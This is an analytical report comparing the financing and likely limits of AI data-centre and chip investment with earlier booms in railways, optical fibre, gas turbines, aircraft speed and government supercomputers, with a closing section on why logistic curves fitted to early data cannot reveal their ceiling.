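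Chip factories have more in common with reactors, because they cost tens of billions of dollars, need specialised construction workers and change with each process node. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production in late 2024, after a delay that it blamed on a shortage of skilled workers. But TSMC, like South Korea's nuclear utility, runs its own plants and orders new ones repeatedly, so it can apply what it learns. Its factories have become more expensive mainly because each new node needs more complex equipment, whereas American reactors became more expensive even when the design stayed the same.

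## Railways, optical fibre and gas turbines: how investment outran revenue

American reactors took ten years to build and cost several times their estimates. Railways, fibre networks and gas-fired power plants opened much sooner and mostly worked as planned, yet their construction booms also collapsed. Their owners had built more capacity than customers would pay for.

The booms developed in similar ways. A new technology earned good money for its first owners, and investors and lenders financed more of it based on forecasts of growing demand. Several companies then built for the same customers. If five companies each build enough capacity to serve a third of a market, they build 1.67 times what it needs, even if their forecast of total demand is right.

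When the new capacity opens, owners compete for customers and prices fall. They have already spent the money, so selling at any price above running costs is better than leaving the asset idle. Lenders see the poor returns and withdraw, and new construction drops. Usage can keep growing throughout, because what matters to investors is a ratio:

return on capital = (revenue − running costs) ÷ capital invested

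If sales double while invested capital triples, the return on that capital falls by a third, assuming prices and unit costs stay the same. It falls further if prices drop.

### British railways in the 1840s

A British railway company needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so the number of miles authorised each year is a good record of investors' enthusiasm. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, puts it at 91 miles in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. The figure then fell to 1,354 in 1847 and 8 in 1850. From 1844 to 1847 Parliament authorised about 9,400 miles, more than four times the network in service in 1844, though companies never built some of those lines.

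Odlyzko's figures also show what happened to spending, to the network and to its revenue. The GDP shares are calculated from his data.

| Year | Investment, £ million | Share of GDP | Miles in service | Revenue, £ million | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 2,148 | 5.0 | £2,328 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,441 | 6.1 | £2,499 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 3,036 | 7.5 | £2,470 |
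| 1847 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 3,945 | 8.4 | £2,129 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 5,345 | 9.8 | £1,833 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 4.2% | 6,032 | 11.4 | £1,890 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 6,621 | 12.7 | £1,918 |
| 1851 | 9.9 | 1.8% | 6,890 | 14.4 | £2,090 |
| 1856 | 9.0 | 1.2% | 8,707 | 22.0 | £2,527 |

Railway spending peaked in 1847, when it made up half of all investment in Britain. Almost all of the money came from private individuals. Authorisations had peaked a year earlier, and openings peaked a year later, at 1,400 miles of line, before falling to 269 miles by 1851. Companies kept building long after their shareholders had lost faith, because finishing a line for a small return was better than abandoning it for none.

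Railway use grew every year, and total revenue never fell. But revenue per mile dropped by 27 per cent between 1845 and 1848 and did not pass its old peak until 1856. For every £100 of capital, the railways took in £6.90 in 1845 and £4.90 in 1849, before running costs. An investor could earn about 4 per cent on a secured loan without the risk of owning railway shares. The novelist Charlotte Brontë's shares in the York & North Midland Railway, which had once cost £50 and risen to £120, were worth £20 by the end of 1849.

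Odlyzko argues that investors could have known better, since reliable measures of demand already showed that it would not support the expected profits. But they had a reason to ignore the warnings. An earlier railway mania in the 1830s, about half as large, had collapsed in 1837, yet its lines became profitable within a few years. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) treats that episode as a counterexample to the view that wild speculation always ends badly, but investors who took it as their model in 1845 lost heavily.

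### American fibre networks, 1996 to 2002

In the late 1990s American telecoms companies laid long-distance optical fibre for internet traffic that many people believed was doubling every 100 days. *off-topic*, a post on a network engineers' mailing list, cites a US Department of Commerce paper of April 1998 that made this claim and credited it to UUNET, one of the largest operators of the internet's main long-distance links.

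Measured internet traffic grew far more slowly than a doubling every 100 days. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko put the rate at about 100 per cent a year, which multiplies traffic by 8 over three years. Doubling every 100 days is growth of 12.6x a year, which multiplies traffic by almost 2,000 over the same period. A company that built for the faster rate would have had about 250 times the capacity it needed after three years.

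The claim had once been roughly true. Traffic on American backbones rose about 90-fold in the two years to the end of 1996, from 16 to about 1,500 terabytes a month. Growth then returned to its earlier rate. Some of the later confusion came from mixing up capacity and traffic. Mike O'Dell of UUNET said in May 2000 that its network's capacity was doubling every four months. At the end of that year he wrote that traffic was doubling annually while capacity grew eightfold. On those figures, the share of the network in use would fall by three-quarters every year.

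Building the long-haul networks cost on the order of $100 billion, by Odlyzko's estimate. For years afterwards, operators used only a single-digit percentage of the fibre they had installed. That low percentage overstates the waste, because digging a trench is expensive and adding strands is cheap, so a sensible builder lays spare fibre. But with so much fibre unused, new construction could stop while traffic kept growing. If 5 per cent of the fibre was in use and traffic doubled every year, the existing fibre would last more than four years. Better equipment extended that by sending more data down each strand.

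Most of the companies that built the networks went bankrupt. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom, which owned UUNET and had falsified its accounts, followed in July. Internet users fared much better than the investors, because the fibre stayed in the ground and new owners could buy it cheaply.

### American gas-fired power plants, 1998 to 2005

Between 1995 and 2002, Washington, D.C., and 22 states began opening their electricity markets to competition. Independent developers, known as merchant generators, could then build power plants, but without the guaranteed customers that had protected the old utilities. They chose gas turbines, which were cheap, quick to install and easy to find sites for.

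Engineering News-Record's *Power Reaches High Plateau* counted about 83,000 megawatts of new power plants from 1999 to 2001 and another 300,000 to 400,000 in the pipeline. Almost nobody expected developers to build all of those, but several analysts in late 2001 still dismissed the risk of a glut. Power Magazine's *Stressed merchant industry hopes for better days* (2006) gives the additions that followed, covering plants of all kinds:

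| Year | Capacity added, megawatts |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 77,100 |
| 2003 | 50,678 |
| 2004 | 27,033 |
| 2005 | 20,003 |

The four-year total of about 175,000 megawatts is roughly half of the earlier pipeline. Annual additions fell by 74 per cent between their peak and 2005. They then stayed between 12,000 and 21,000 megawatts for several years, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration.

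Platt's *Boom-Bust and Financial Pressures in the Energy Industries* attributes the collapse to high gas prices in 2000 and 2001, California's electricity crisis, the failure of the energy company Enron, saturated markets in Texas and New England, and the withdrawal of credit. Several of the largest merchant generators went bankrupt, including NRG Energy and Mirant in 2003 and Calpine in 2005.

Americans' electricity use kept growing, but the new gas plants ran for fewer hours because gas prices had risen faster than electricity prices, according to a speaker in projectfinance.law's *A new dawn?*, an industry discussion. In 2004, growth in demand exceeded additions to capacity for the first time since 1999. Power companies ran the surviving plants much more after about 2008, when shale drilling made gas cheap, but by then many of the original investors had lost their money.

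The bust also affected turbine manufacturers. Industrial Info Resources' *The Status of U.S. Combustion Turbine Generation* (2004) counted 1,433 turbine units installed since 1999, which made up about 60 per cent of the American fleet's capacity. Manufacturers had expanded to meet those orders and then lost most of them, which helps explain why they have been slow to add production for data centres. Twenty years after the glut, turbine production has become a bottleneck. *Progress and peril* (2026), part of the Bank for International Settlements' annual report, mentions order backlogs of three to five years for the gas turbines used in exporting natural gas.

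### AI investment compared with earlier booms

Most spending on AI infrastructure comes from five American companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Analysts call them hyperscalers, after the size of their data centres. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reports that their combined capital expenditure rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and projects more than $800 billion for 2026. The 2026 figure is about 2.5 per cent of American GDP, although it includes spending abroad and spending unrelated to AI.

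Van Nieuwerburgh also estimates that the whole American buildout would cost $10.3 trillion over eight years if developers completed 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 and began another 118. The table compares this spending, as an average share of GDP, with earlier booms. The first row averages the figures for Britain in the 1840s, and the other rows are Van Nieuwerburgh's.

| Boom | Period | Average investment per year, share of GDP |
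|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1845–1850 | 4.5% |
| US railways | 1870–1890 | 2.2% |
| US electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| US interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.1% |
| US telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| US AI infrastructure (projected) | 2025–2032 | 3.6% |

These shares are less exact than they look. The rows for electrification and telecoms come from a March draft, in which Van Nieuwerburgh put highways at 1.6 per cent and AI at 2.8 per cent. The AI figure rose by more than a quarter in six months, and it assumes that developers complete the projects in their pipeline, many of which are speculative.

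Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, reach a much calmer conclusion by looking at money already spent. They put American investment in data centres and chip factories at about 1 per cent of GDP in mid-2025, half the rise in technology investment during the 1990s. Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s and Australia's mining boom were more than five times as large. Both estimates can be right, since Aldasoro and colleagues measured the boom before spending nearly doubled, and Van Nieuwerburgh added six years of growth that may not happen. Aldasoro and colleagues also found that a small boom can end badly, because among the booms they compared, growth fell most after the dot-com boom, which was small relative to GDP.

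### From cash flow to borrowing

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres from their own earnings. According to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026), their capital expenditure rose from 38 per cent of operating cash flow in 2020 to 69 per cent in 2025. Their forecasts imply 113 per cent in 2026, which would leave a shortfall of $93 billion.

From 2023 to early 2026, capital expenditure grew about 70 per cent a year and operating cash flow about 23 per cent. Epoch AI extended these trends and projected that capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. For individual companies, it projected early 2027 for Alphabet and the third quarter of 2027 for Meta.

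Alphabet, Meta and Amazon all spent more than their operations brought in during the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The shortfall was $9.1 billion at Alphabet, $2.1 billion at Meta and $33.5 billion at Amazon, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. Together the four companies spent $207 billion on capital projects in the quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier.

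The hyperscalers are borrowing to cover the difference. They issued just over $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, published in November, cites Bank of England figures showing that they were on course to issue more than $305 billion in 2026. Oracle alone raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of new equity in its 2026 financial year, according to IT-Online's *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (2026).

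Bonds account for only part of the debt. In a common arrangement, a separate company owns the data centre, borrows most of its cost from private lenders and leases it to a hyperscaler. The hyperscaler reports rent over many years instead of a large debt now. Meta financed Hyperion, a campus of about 2 gigawatts, this way, selling 80 per cent of the equity. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that debt often covers 70 to 80 per cent of the cost of such buildings and their power supply, far more than one would infer from the hyperscalers' own accounts. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the hyperscalers' AI-related financial exposure, including commitments outside their balance sheets, exceeds $4 trillion.

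### AI revenue so far

AI revenue is growing very fast but is hard to measure. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) cites Synergy Research Group estimates that companies spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier. Growth had sped up for twelve quarters in a row. Synergy attributes about a third of the market to AI-specific services, or roughly $220 billion a year at that quarter's rate. A headline in Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill* (2026) puts AI's share of the hyperscalers' cloud revenue at only 15 per cent, so the total depends heavily on what counts as AI.

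Revenue figures for the AI developers are less reliable. The newsletter *AI Is Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (Mountain Top Times, 2026) cites estimates of $70 billion for OpenAI and $100 billion for Anthropic in 2026, compared with $13.1 billion and $4.6 billion in 2025. Adding these to cloud revenue would count some money twice, because the developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies.

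Reported profits do not yet reflect the full cost of the investment, because a company pays for a chip at once but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts, as depreciation. Business Today reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta recorded $44.5 billion of depreciation in the second quarter of 2026. If they kept spending $207 billion a quarter, depreciation would eventually reach that amount, more than four times its present level, and revenue would have to grow a great deal just to keep profits where they are.

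### Is AI following the same pattern?

In *Progress and peril*, BIS economists see a strong resemblance between AI and the canal, railway, electrification and dot-com booms, in which a real breakthrough attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, offers an explanation for why well-informed companies might overinvest. If only a few suppliers will dominate the market, each company invests partly to take a place from its rivals, which benefits that company but adds nothing to the industry's total revenue. In the paper's model, companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, and around three times that amount where demand is less elastic. The result depends on the winner-take-most assumption. If the market can support many profitable AI suppliers, companies have less reason to overbuild.

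The opposing case is that AI data centres are busy and the companies paying for them are financially much stronger than WorldCom or Mirant were. Fibre operators lit only a small share of the fibre they had laid, whereas S&P Global (2026) reported in March that demand for AI capacity still exceeded supply. All five hyperscalers are profitable, and Epoch AI notes that their profits are growing. Before the boom they carried less debt than other American companies. Microsoft or Alphabet could write off a large investment in AI and survive on its other businesses. Oracle is far less able to absorb such a loss, since its capital expenditure in 2026 is more than twice its operating cash flow.

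Full data centres are good evidence that there is no glut now, but much weaker evidence about whether capacity opening in 2028 will be needed. Britain's railways earned their highest revenue per mile of the decade in 1845, the year before Parliament authorised the most new lines. A shortage can even encourage overbuilding, as BIS points out, because companies respond by signing long contracts for future capacity. Delays in getting power and permits may reduce the risk of overbuilding by spreading construction over more years.

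Some of the demand for computing capacity comes from AI developers that spend more than they earn and rely on investors to cover the difference. If those investors withdrew, the developers would rent fewer chips, even if the public used AI as much as before.

Lenders and shareholders do not seem to agree on the risk. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds charged AI companies about the same interest as other borrowers, with margins of 6.2 percentage points for AI companies and 6.1 for the others, while share prices implied exceptional future profits. Either lenders were charging too little for the risk or shareholders expected too much. There have since been some signs of caution. The market value of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft fell by almost $900 billion after their third-quarter results, and the Bank of England reports that some private credit funds have become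 more selective about data centres. But the year's record bond sales show that lenders have so far not withdrawn credit on anything like the scale that ended the gas-plant boom.

### How quickly chips lose value

Railway investors could wait ten years for traffic to catch up, because the track was still useful when it did. Owners of AI chips have much less time. The income that an asset has to earn each year to repay its cost, after running costs, depends on its useful life L and the interest rate r:

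yearly income per dollar invested = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ᴸ)

At an interest rate of 8 per cent, an asset that lasts 40 years has to earn about 8 cents a year for every dollar invested, one that lasts 20 years 10 cents, and a chip that lasts five years 25 cents.

Competition from newer chips can raise the required income further. If the rent for an old chip fell as fast as price-performance improves, at 1.49x a year, its owner would need to earn about 45 cents in the first year for each dollar spent on it, because later years would bring in much less. Rents can hold up better than this during a shortage. If demand arrived two years late, a railway company would pay some extra interest, but the chip's owner would lose more than half of the expected income.

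Chips are therefore poor security for a loan. Borrowing against them is becoming more common, but Van Nieuwerburgh considers it much riskier than aircraft leasing, where lenders can usually count on reselling the aircraft. Chips and other computing equipment make up about two-thirds of the $8.2 billion cost of a 200-megawatt AI campus. The rest is the building and its power supply, which would keep their value longer after a bust if newer chips still fitted the racks and cooling.

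The short life of chips would help the industry recover from a glut, because surplus chips would soon be obsolete, whereas surplus fibre could hold back new construction for years. But it also means that a long bust could reduce the total stock of computing power, which never happened to Britain's railway network in the 1840s. Suppose again that yearly additions of computing power have been growing 2.5x a year, and that every chip lasts exactly five years. If additions then fell by 80 per cent and stayed there, the stock would still rise by about 21 per cent over the next three years, because the chips wearing out would come from the smaller purchases of the early boom. The much larger purchases of the boom's last two years would then wear out, and five years into the bust the stock would be about 40 per cent smaller than when the bust began. Owners who could not afford replacements would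 probably keep old chips running for longer, which would delay the decline and make it more gradual.

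## Aircraft and supercomputers: how buyers stopped paying for the next step

Investors built more railways, fibre networks and gas-fired power plants than customers would pay for. Aircraft speed, by contrast, stalled because nobody wanted to pay for the faster planes that engineers could have built after the 1970s. Growth in government supercomputers slowed for similar reasons after 2013, and those machines are the closest hardware precedent for AI compute.

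### Speed records by engine type

These are some of the official speed records for crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines, which burn fuel with oxygen from the atmosphere.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed, km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston | 41 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet with afterburner | 1,822 |
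| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Turbojet with afterburner | 3,332 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Turbojet with afterburner | 3,530 |

The airspeed record rose about 9 per cent a year from 1906 to 1939. Propellers then limited further gains because they lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. Jet engines avoided that problem, and the record rose 6.5 per cent a year from 1945 to 1965. It has risen only 6 per cent in total since 1965, and the record set in 1976 still stands.

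Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on forecasting AI, attributes the last speed record to ramjets, engines that compress air only by moving forward. But the SR-71, which set that record, had turbojets. At high speed they worked much like ramjets, sending some of the air around the engine core and straight to the afterburner. There is stronger evidence for the essay's other claim, that nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better.

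Flying faster did become physically harder. Air heats up when a fast aircraft brings it to a halt, and its temperature in kelvins is roughly:

temperature = outside temperature × (1 + 0.2 × M²)

M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. At cruising altitude, where the air is about −56°C, the formula gives −25°C for an ordinary airliner at Mach 0.85, 117°C at Mach 2 and 388°C at the SR-71's Mach 3.2. Lockheed had to build the SR-71 mostly from titanium, which was expensive and hard to work.

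It was physically possible to fly faster than the SR-71's 3,530 km/h. The rocket-powered X-15 carried a pilot at 7,274 km/h in 1967, and NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached about 10,900 km/h with an air-breathing engine in 2004. Both needed another aircraft to carry them into the air, and their engines ran only briefly, so a practical successor to the SR-71 would have been a large and costly project. The obvious customers, air forces, by then used satellites for much of their reconnaissance. The US Air Force retired the SR-71 for good in 1998 and announced no faster replacement.

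### Concorde and the price of speed

The jet airliners of the late 1950s cruised at roughly 900 km/h, and today's fly at about the same speed. Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, flew at about Mach 2 and cut the London to New York flight from about seven hours to three and a half.

Its main technical problem was drag. The fuel that an aircraft burns per kilometre follows from:

fuel per km ∝ weight ÷ (lift-to-drag ratio × engine efficiency)

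Concorde's lift-to-drag ratio at Mach 2 was about 7, compared with about 17 for a cruising Boeing 747, so each tonne of aircraft needed about 2.4 times as much thrust. Concorde also weighed about twice as much per passenger, because it had only about 100 seats. Its engines were efficient at Mach 2, but it still used roughly four to five times as much fuel per passenger as the 747.

Noise reduced the market further, because a supersonic aircraft's shock wave reaches people on the ground as a sonic boom. The United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973, which confined Concorde mostly to ocean routes. Congress had already stopped funding a larger American rival in 1971. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 Concordes, but only British Airways and Air France flew it, with 14 aircraft between them. The British and French governments never recovered the development cost,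 whereas Boeing could spread the cost of the 747 over more than 1,500 aircraft.

Each further increase in speed was also worth less to passengers. Doubling an airliner's speed cuts a seven-hour flight by three and a half hours, but doubling it again saves only another hour and three-quarters, and neither shortens the time spent at airports. Most passengers preferred cheaper tickets to faster flights. Airlines carried about 300 million passengers in 1970 and more than 4 billion in 2019, even though airliners got no faster.

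### The slowdown in government supercomputers

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest known supercomputers twice a year since 1993, based on how quickly each one solves a large system of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. Speeds are in petaflops (10¹⁵ FLOP per second) or exaflops (10¹⁸). Government laboratories own most of the largest machines. The table shows the combined performance of all 500 and growth factors calculated from those totals.

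| Period | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 – June 2013 | 0.00117 petaflops | 223 petaflops | 1.84x |
| June 2013 – June 2018 | 223 petaflops | 1,210 petaflops | 1.40x |
| June 2018 – June 2026 | 1,210 petaflops | 18,730 petaflops | 1.41x |

The early and 2018 totals come from Strohmaier (2018), in *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List*, and the latest total comes from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). At the old rate, the list would have reached about 600 exaflops by June 2026, about 32 times the actual total.

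Growth slowed abruptly after June 2013. The Register's *Top500* (2013) noted that the total had risen from 123 to 223 petaflops in a year and projected that it would reach an exaflop in about two more years, but it took five. A single new Chinese machine, Tianhe-2, supplied 34 of the 223 petaflops. Over the following year the total grew only 1.23x, to 274 petaflops, and TOP500's *Highlights* (2014) reported the lowest turnover of machines in two decades.

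The smallest machines on the list had started to fall behind five years earlier. According to The Next Platform (2019), their growth did not recover when the economy did, although some people had blamed the recession for the slowdown. Many of these machines belonged to companies, which bought less when new processors offered less for the money. Government laboratories had stable budgets and could save for an extra year or two to buy a proportionally larger machine. This kept the combined total on trend until 2013, when the laboratories could no longer wait longer between purchases.

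The TOP500's editors have given two explanations for the slowdown. In *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) attributed it to slower growth in the number of processors per machine. In new machines without accelerators, speed per processor grew 1.45x a year throughout, while the number of processors grew 1.29x a year until 2008 and only 1.07x afterwards. Multiplying these rates gives overall performance growth of 1.87x a year before the change and 1.55x after it, close to what they measured. In 2019 Strohmaier instead blamed the end of the voltage reductions that had allowed faster chips without extra power.

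Power probably links the two explanations. Manufacturers could still make each processor faster by adding cores, but a buyer who also kept adding processors would face a rising electricity bill. The highest power draw of any machine on the TOP500 list rose from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to 17.8 in 2017 (Feldman, 2017, *TOP500 Meanderings*). A laboratory that outgrew its building's power supply had to expand that supply, wait for more efficient hardware or rent computing elsewhere.

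Budgets grew much less than power use. *Reinventing High Performance Computing* (Reed, Gannon and Dongarra, 2022) says Japan invested about $500 million in the Earth Simulator, the fastest machine of 2002, including its building. Two decades later, the first three American exascale machines cost roughly $600 million each.

Laboratories also kept their machines longer. The average age of a system on the list was 7.6 months until 2008 and then doubled to about 15 months. Keeping machines longer slows growth only while the average age is still rising. With growth of 1.84x a year, an increase of seven months causes a one-time reduction of about 30 per cent in the list's performance. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025) found that about 100 new systems a year have joined the list since 2020, which implies an average age of perhaps two and a half years.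 Even that would explain only a factor of about three out of the 32.

Particle accelerators also depended on governments to pay for each step. The beam energy of the largest ones grew about 1.3x a year, from 80,000 electronvolts in 1931 to 900 billion in 1986. The American Superconducting Super Collider was meant to reach 20 trillion in an 87-kilometre ring in Texas. Its estimated cost rose from about $4.4 billion to more than $10 billion, and Congress cancelled it in October 1993 after spending about $2 billion. Europe's Large Hadron Collider, which reused an existing tunnel, reached 6.8 trillion electronvolts in 2022, which is growth of about 1.06x a year since 1986. Physicists knew how to build the larger machine, but after Congress stopped funding it, no company had a commercial reason to pay for it.

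### An exaflop within 20 megawatts

A 2008 study for DARPA, the American military's research agency, set a limit of 20 megawatts for an exaflop machine, with a target date of 2015. The limit reflected what a laboratory could afford to run. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024) gives electricity prices of €0.15 to €0.29 per kilowatt-hour at German computing centres. At those prices, a constant 20 megawatts would cost €26 million to €51 million a year.

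The target required 50 gigaflops (50 billion FLOP per second) per watt. The most efficient system of late 2013 reached 4.5, according to Benhari and colleagues, so an exaflop machine with that efficiency would have drawn about 220 megawatts. Summit, the fastest machine in June 2018, reached 13.9, which would still have meant 72 megawatts. Benhari and colleagues also cite a forecast that exascale machines would draw up to 100 megawatts. By 2017, Feldman was describing the goal as 20 to 30 megawatts.

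The Next Platform reported the first official exaflop on 30 May 2022. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, reached 1.1 exaflops using 21.1 megawatts, or about 19 megawatts per exaflop. It met the efficiency target seven years late. Reed and colleagues estimate that the American exascale project cost $1.8 billion over seven years, excluding the machines.

Not every later machine has matched it. The power column in TOP500's June 2026 results gives these ratios:

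| Machine | Exaflops | Megawatts | Megawatts per exaflop |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | 1.00 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| El Capitan, US | 1.81 | 29.7 | 16.4 |
| Frontier, US | 1.35 | 24.6 | 18.2 |
| LineShine, China | 2.20 | 42.2 | 19.2 |
| Aurora, US | 1.01 | 38.7 | 38.2 |

LineShine, the fastest machine of 2026, is twice as fast as Frontier was in 2022 and uses twice the power. It runs entirely on Chinese general-purpose processors, so it does not show the best efficiency available. But even JUPITER needs only about a sixth less power per exaflop than Frontier did in 2022, so a much faster machine would need a much bigger power supply.

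### AI companies as the new buyers

AI companies have paid for machines far beyond the limits that laboratories accepted. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5x a year, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6x a year. Hardware cost grew 1.9x a year and power 2.0x.

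In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a government machine that cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars and needed 13 megawatts including cooling. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, whose hardware cost an estimated $7 billion and which needed 300 megawatts. Colossus had more than 50 times Summit's performance, for 35 times the cost and 23 times the power. Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from less than 40 per cent to about 80 per cent.

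Most of the extra growth came from spending. Dividing annual performance growth of 2.5x by annual cost growth of 1.9x gives about 1.3x a year at constant cost, close to the TOP500 list's 1.4x since 2013. A useful computer does little to raise a laboratory's budget, whereas a company that expects revenue from a larger machine can raise money to build it. The performance of leading government-owned AI systems still grew 1.9x a year, compared with 2.7x for company-owned ones. The US government's El Capitan had 22 per cent of the performance of xAI's Colossus.

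These figures are approximate because the dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of AI supercomputing capacity and most of the costs are estimates. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the shift towards private ownership was probably larger than the data show.

The new buyers did not restore the old trend for scientists, partly because chipmakers now design their products for the lower-precision arithmetic used in AI. Scientists also compete with AI companies for parts. The November 2026 Top500 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the list's organisers blame AI companies' demand for memory and other components. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) puts the combined performance of the listed systems at 19.57 exaflops,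 up 4.4 per cent in six months. The total had risen 25 per cent in the previous six months, so one slow half-year is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown.

Microsoft's Eagle, seventh on the list, reaches 0.56 exaflops with 14,400 H100 chips. At that rate, about 500,000 H100s would match all 500 machines together. The world's AI chips amount to more than 15 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Tom's Hardware. This rough comparison overstates the gap for scientific work, because many newer AI chips are relatively weak at 64-bit calculations.

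AI companies could also decide that a larger machine is not worth its price. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) argues that they already have. Lockwood helped run Microsoft's training clusters and now works for VAST, a data-infrastructure company. His main example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI launched at 15 times the price per token of its mainstream model and withdrew within months. A reasoning model that probably needed a smaller machine had a much better reception. He thinks companies are still completing giant clusters mainly because they committed to them years ago.

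One disappointing model is limited evidence, and Lockwood describes his argument as partly extrapolation and opinion. The largest sites have also kept growing. The Epoch AI figures in ITPro's report put the two biggest at a combined 2.1 million H100 equivalents in November 2026, so the larger has at least five times as many as Colossus had in March 2025. But if Lockwood is right about old commitments, construction would continue for some time after the case for it had weakened. Companies could also spend the same money on many smaller clusters, much as airlines bought 747s instead of Concordes. The largest training runs might then stop growing while total compute capacity kept rising.

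## What a growth curve can and cannot say about its own end

Clock speeds, reactor orders and the airspeed record all grew fast until shortly before they stopped growing. To predict such an end from past figures alone, without an account of the technology or its buyers, forecasters usually fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts out almost exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. But early data fit such a curve about equally well whether the ceiling is ten times the present level or a thousand times.

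### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

A logistic curve has the formula:

N = C ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

N is the quantity at time t, C is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the date at which N reaches half the ceiling. At any moment:

growth rate = r × (1 − N ÷ C)

The growth rate therefore falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 0.1 per cent of its ceiling, a quantity has lost 0.1 per cent of its initial growth rate, and at 10 per cent it has lost 10 per cent. The logistic curve is also below an exponential that never slows by the same percentage. The table gives these figures for a quantity that starts out growing 4x a year.

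| Share of ceiling reached | Growth over the past year | Gap below the exponential | Growth still to come | Time until half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.0x | 0.1% | 1,000x | 5.0 years |
| 1% | 4.0x | 1% | 100x | 3.3 years |
| 10% | 3.7x | 10% | 10x | 1.6 years |
| 50% | 2.5x | 50% | 2x | none |

Suppose one forecaster puts the ceiling at a thousand times the present level and another puts it at ten times. Their ceilings differ by a factor of 100, but their curves differ by only about 10 per cent today. Last year's growth was 4.0x on the first curve and 3.7x on the second. Epoch AI's interval for annual growth in the training compute of notable models, based on 14 years of data, is 3.7x to 4.6x. That range includes both rates, so the data could not show which forecaster is right.

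Measurements of AI capability are even less precise. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This raised the estimated growth from 4.6x to 6.9x a year, partly because the two estimates cover slightly different models.

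METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR did not fit a logistic curve partly because, with data from only the left side of the curve, small differences can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. The shape of the curve also depends on the scale, and the same progress could look like a straight line on a different one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, questions whether equal multiples of task length are equal steps in difficulty.

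A logistic curve is much more useful when its ceiling can be estimated from evidence other than the curve itself. In an epidemic, for example, the number of people who can catch the disease limits the number of cases.

### Slowdowns that arrived late or not at all

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes projections for solar power in its yearly World Energy Outlook. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a chart by the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares these projections with the actual figures. In edition after edition, the IEA showed yearly installations levelling off near their latest value, but installations kept rising. The IEA calls its projections scenarios rather than forecasts, though many readers used them as forecasts.

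*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) cites an optimistic IEA scenario in which solar panels would generate 16 per cent of the world's electricity in 2050. Solar panels already generated about 7 per cent in 2024, and at recent growth rates they would pass 16 per cent before 2030.

Extending the trend, by contrast, overestimated solar growth. Solar energy had grown 42.5 per cent a year for three decades, and Farmer and Lafond calculated that at this rate it would supply 20 per cent of all energy by 2027. Growth has since averaged a little under 30 per cent a year, which leaves solar far short of that share. Its growth slowed, but much less than the IEA's scenarios implied.

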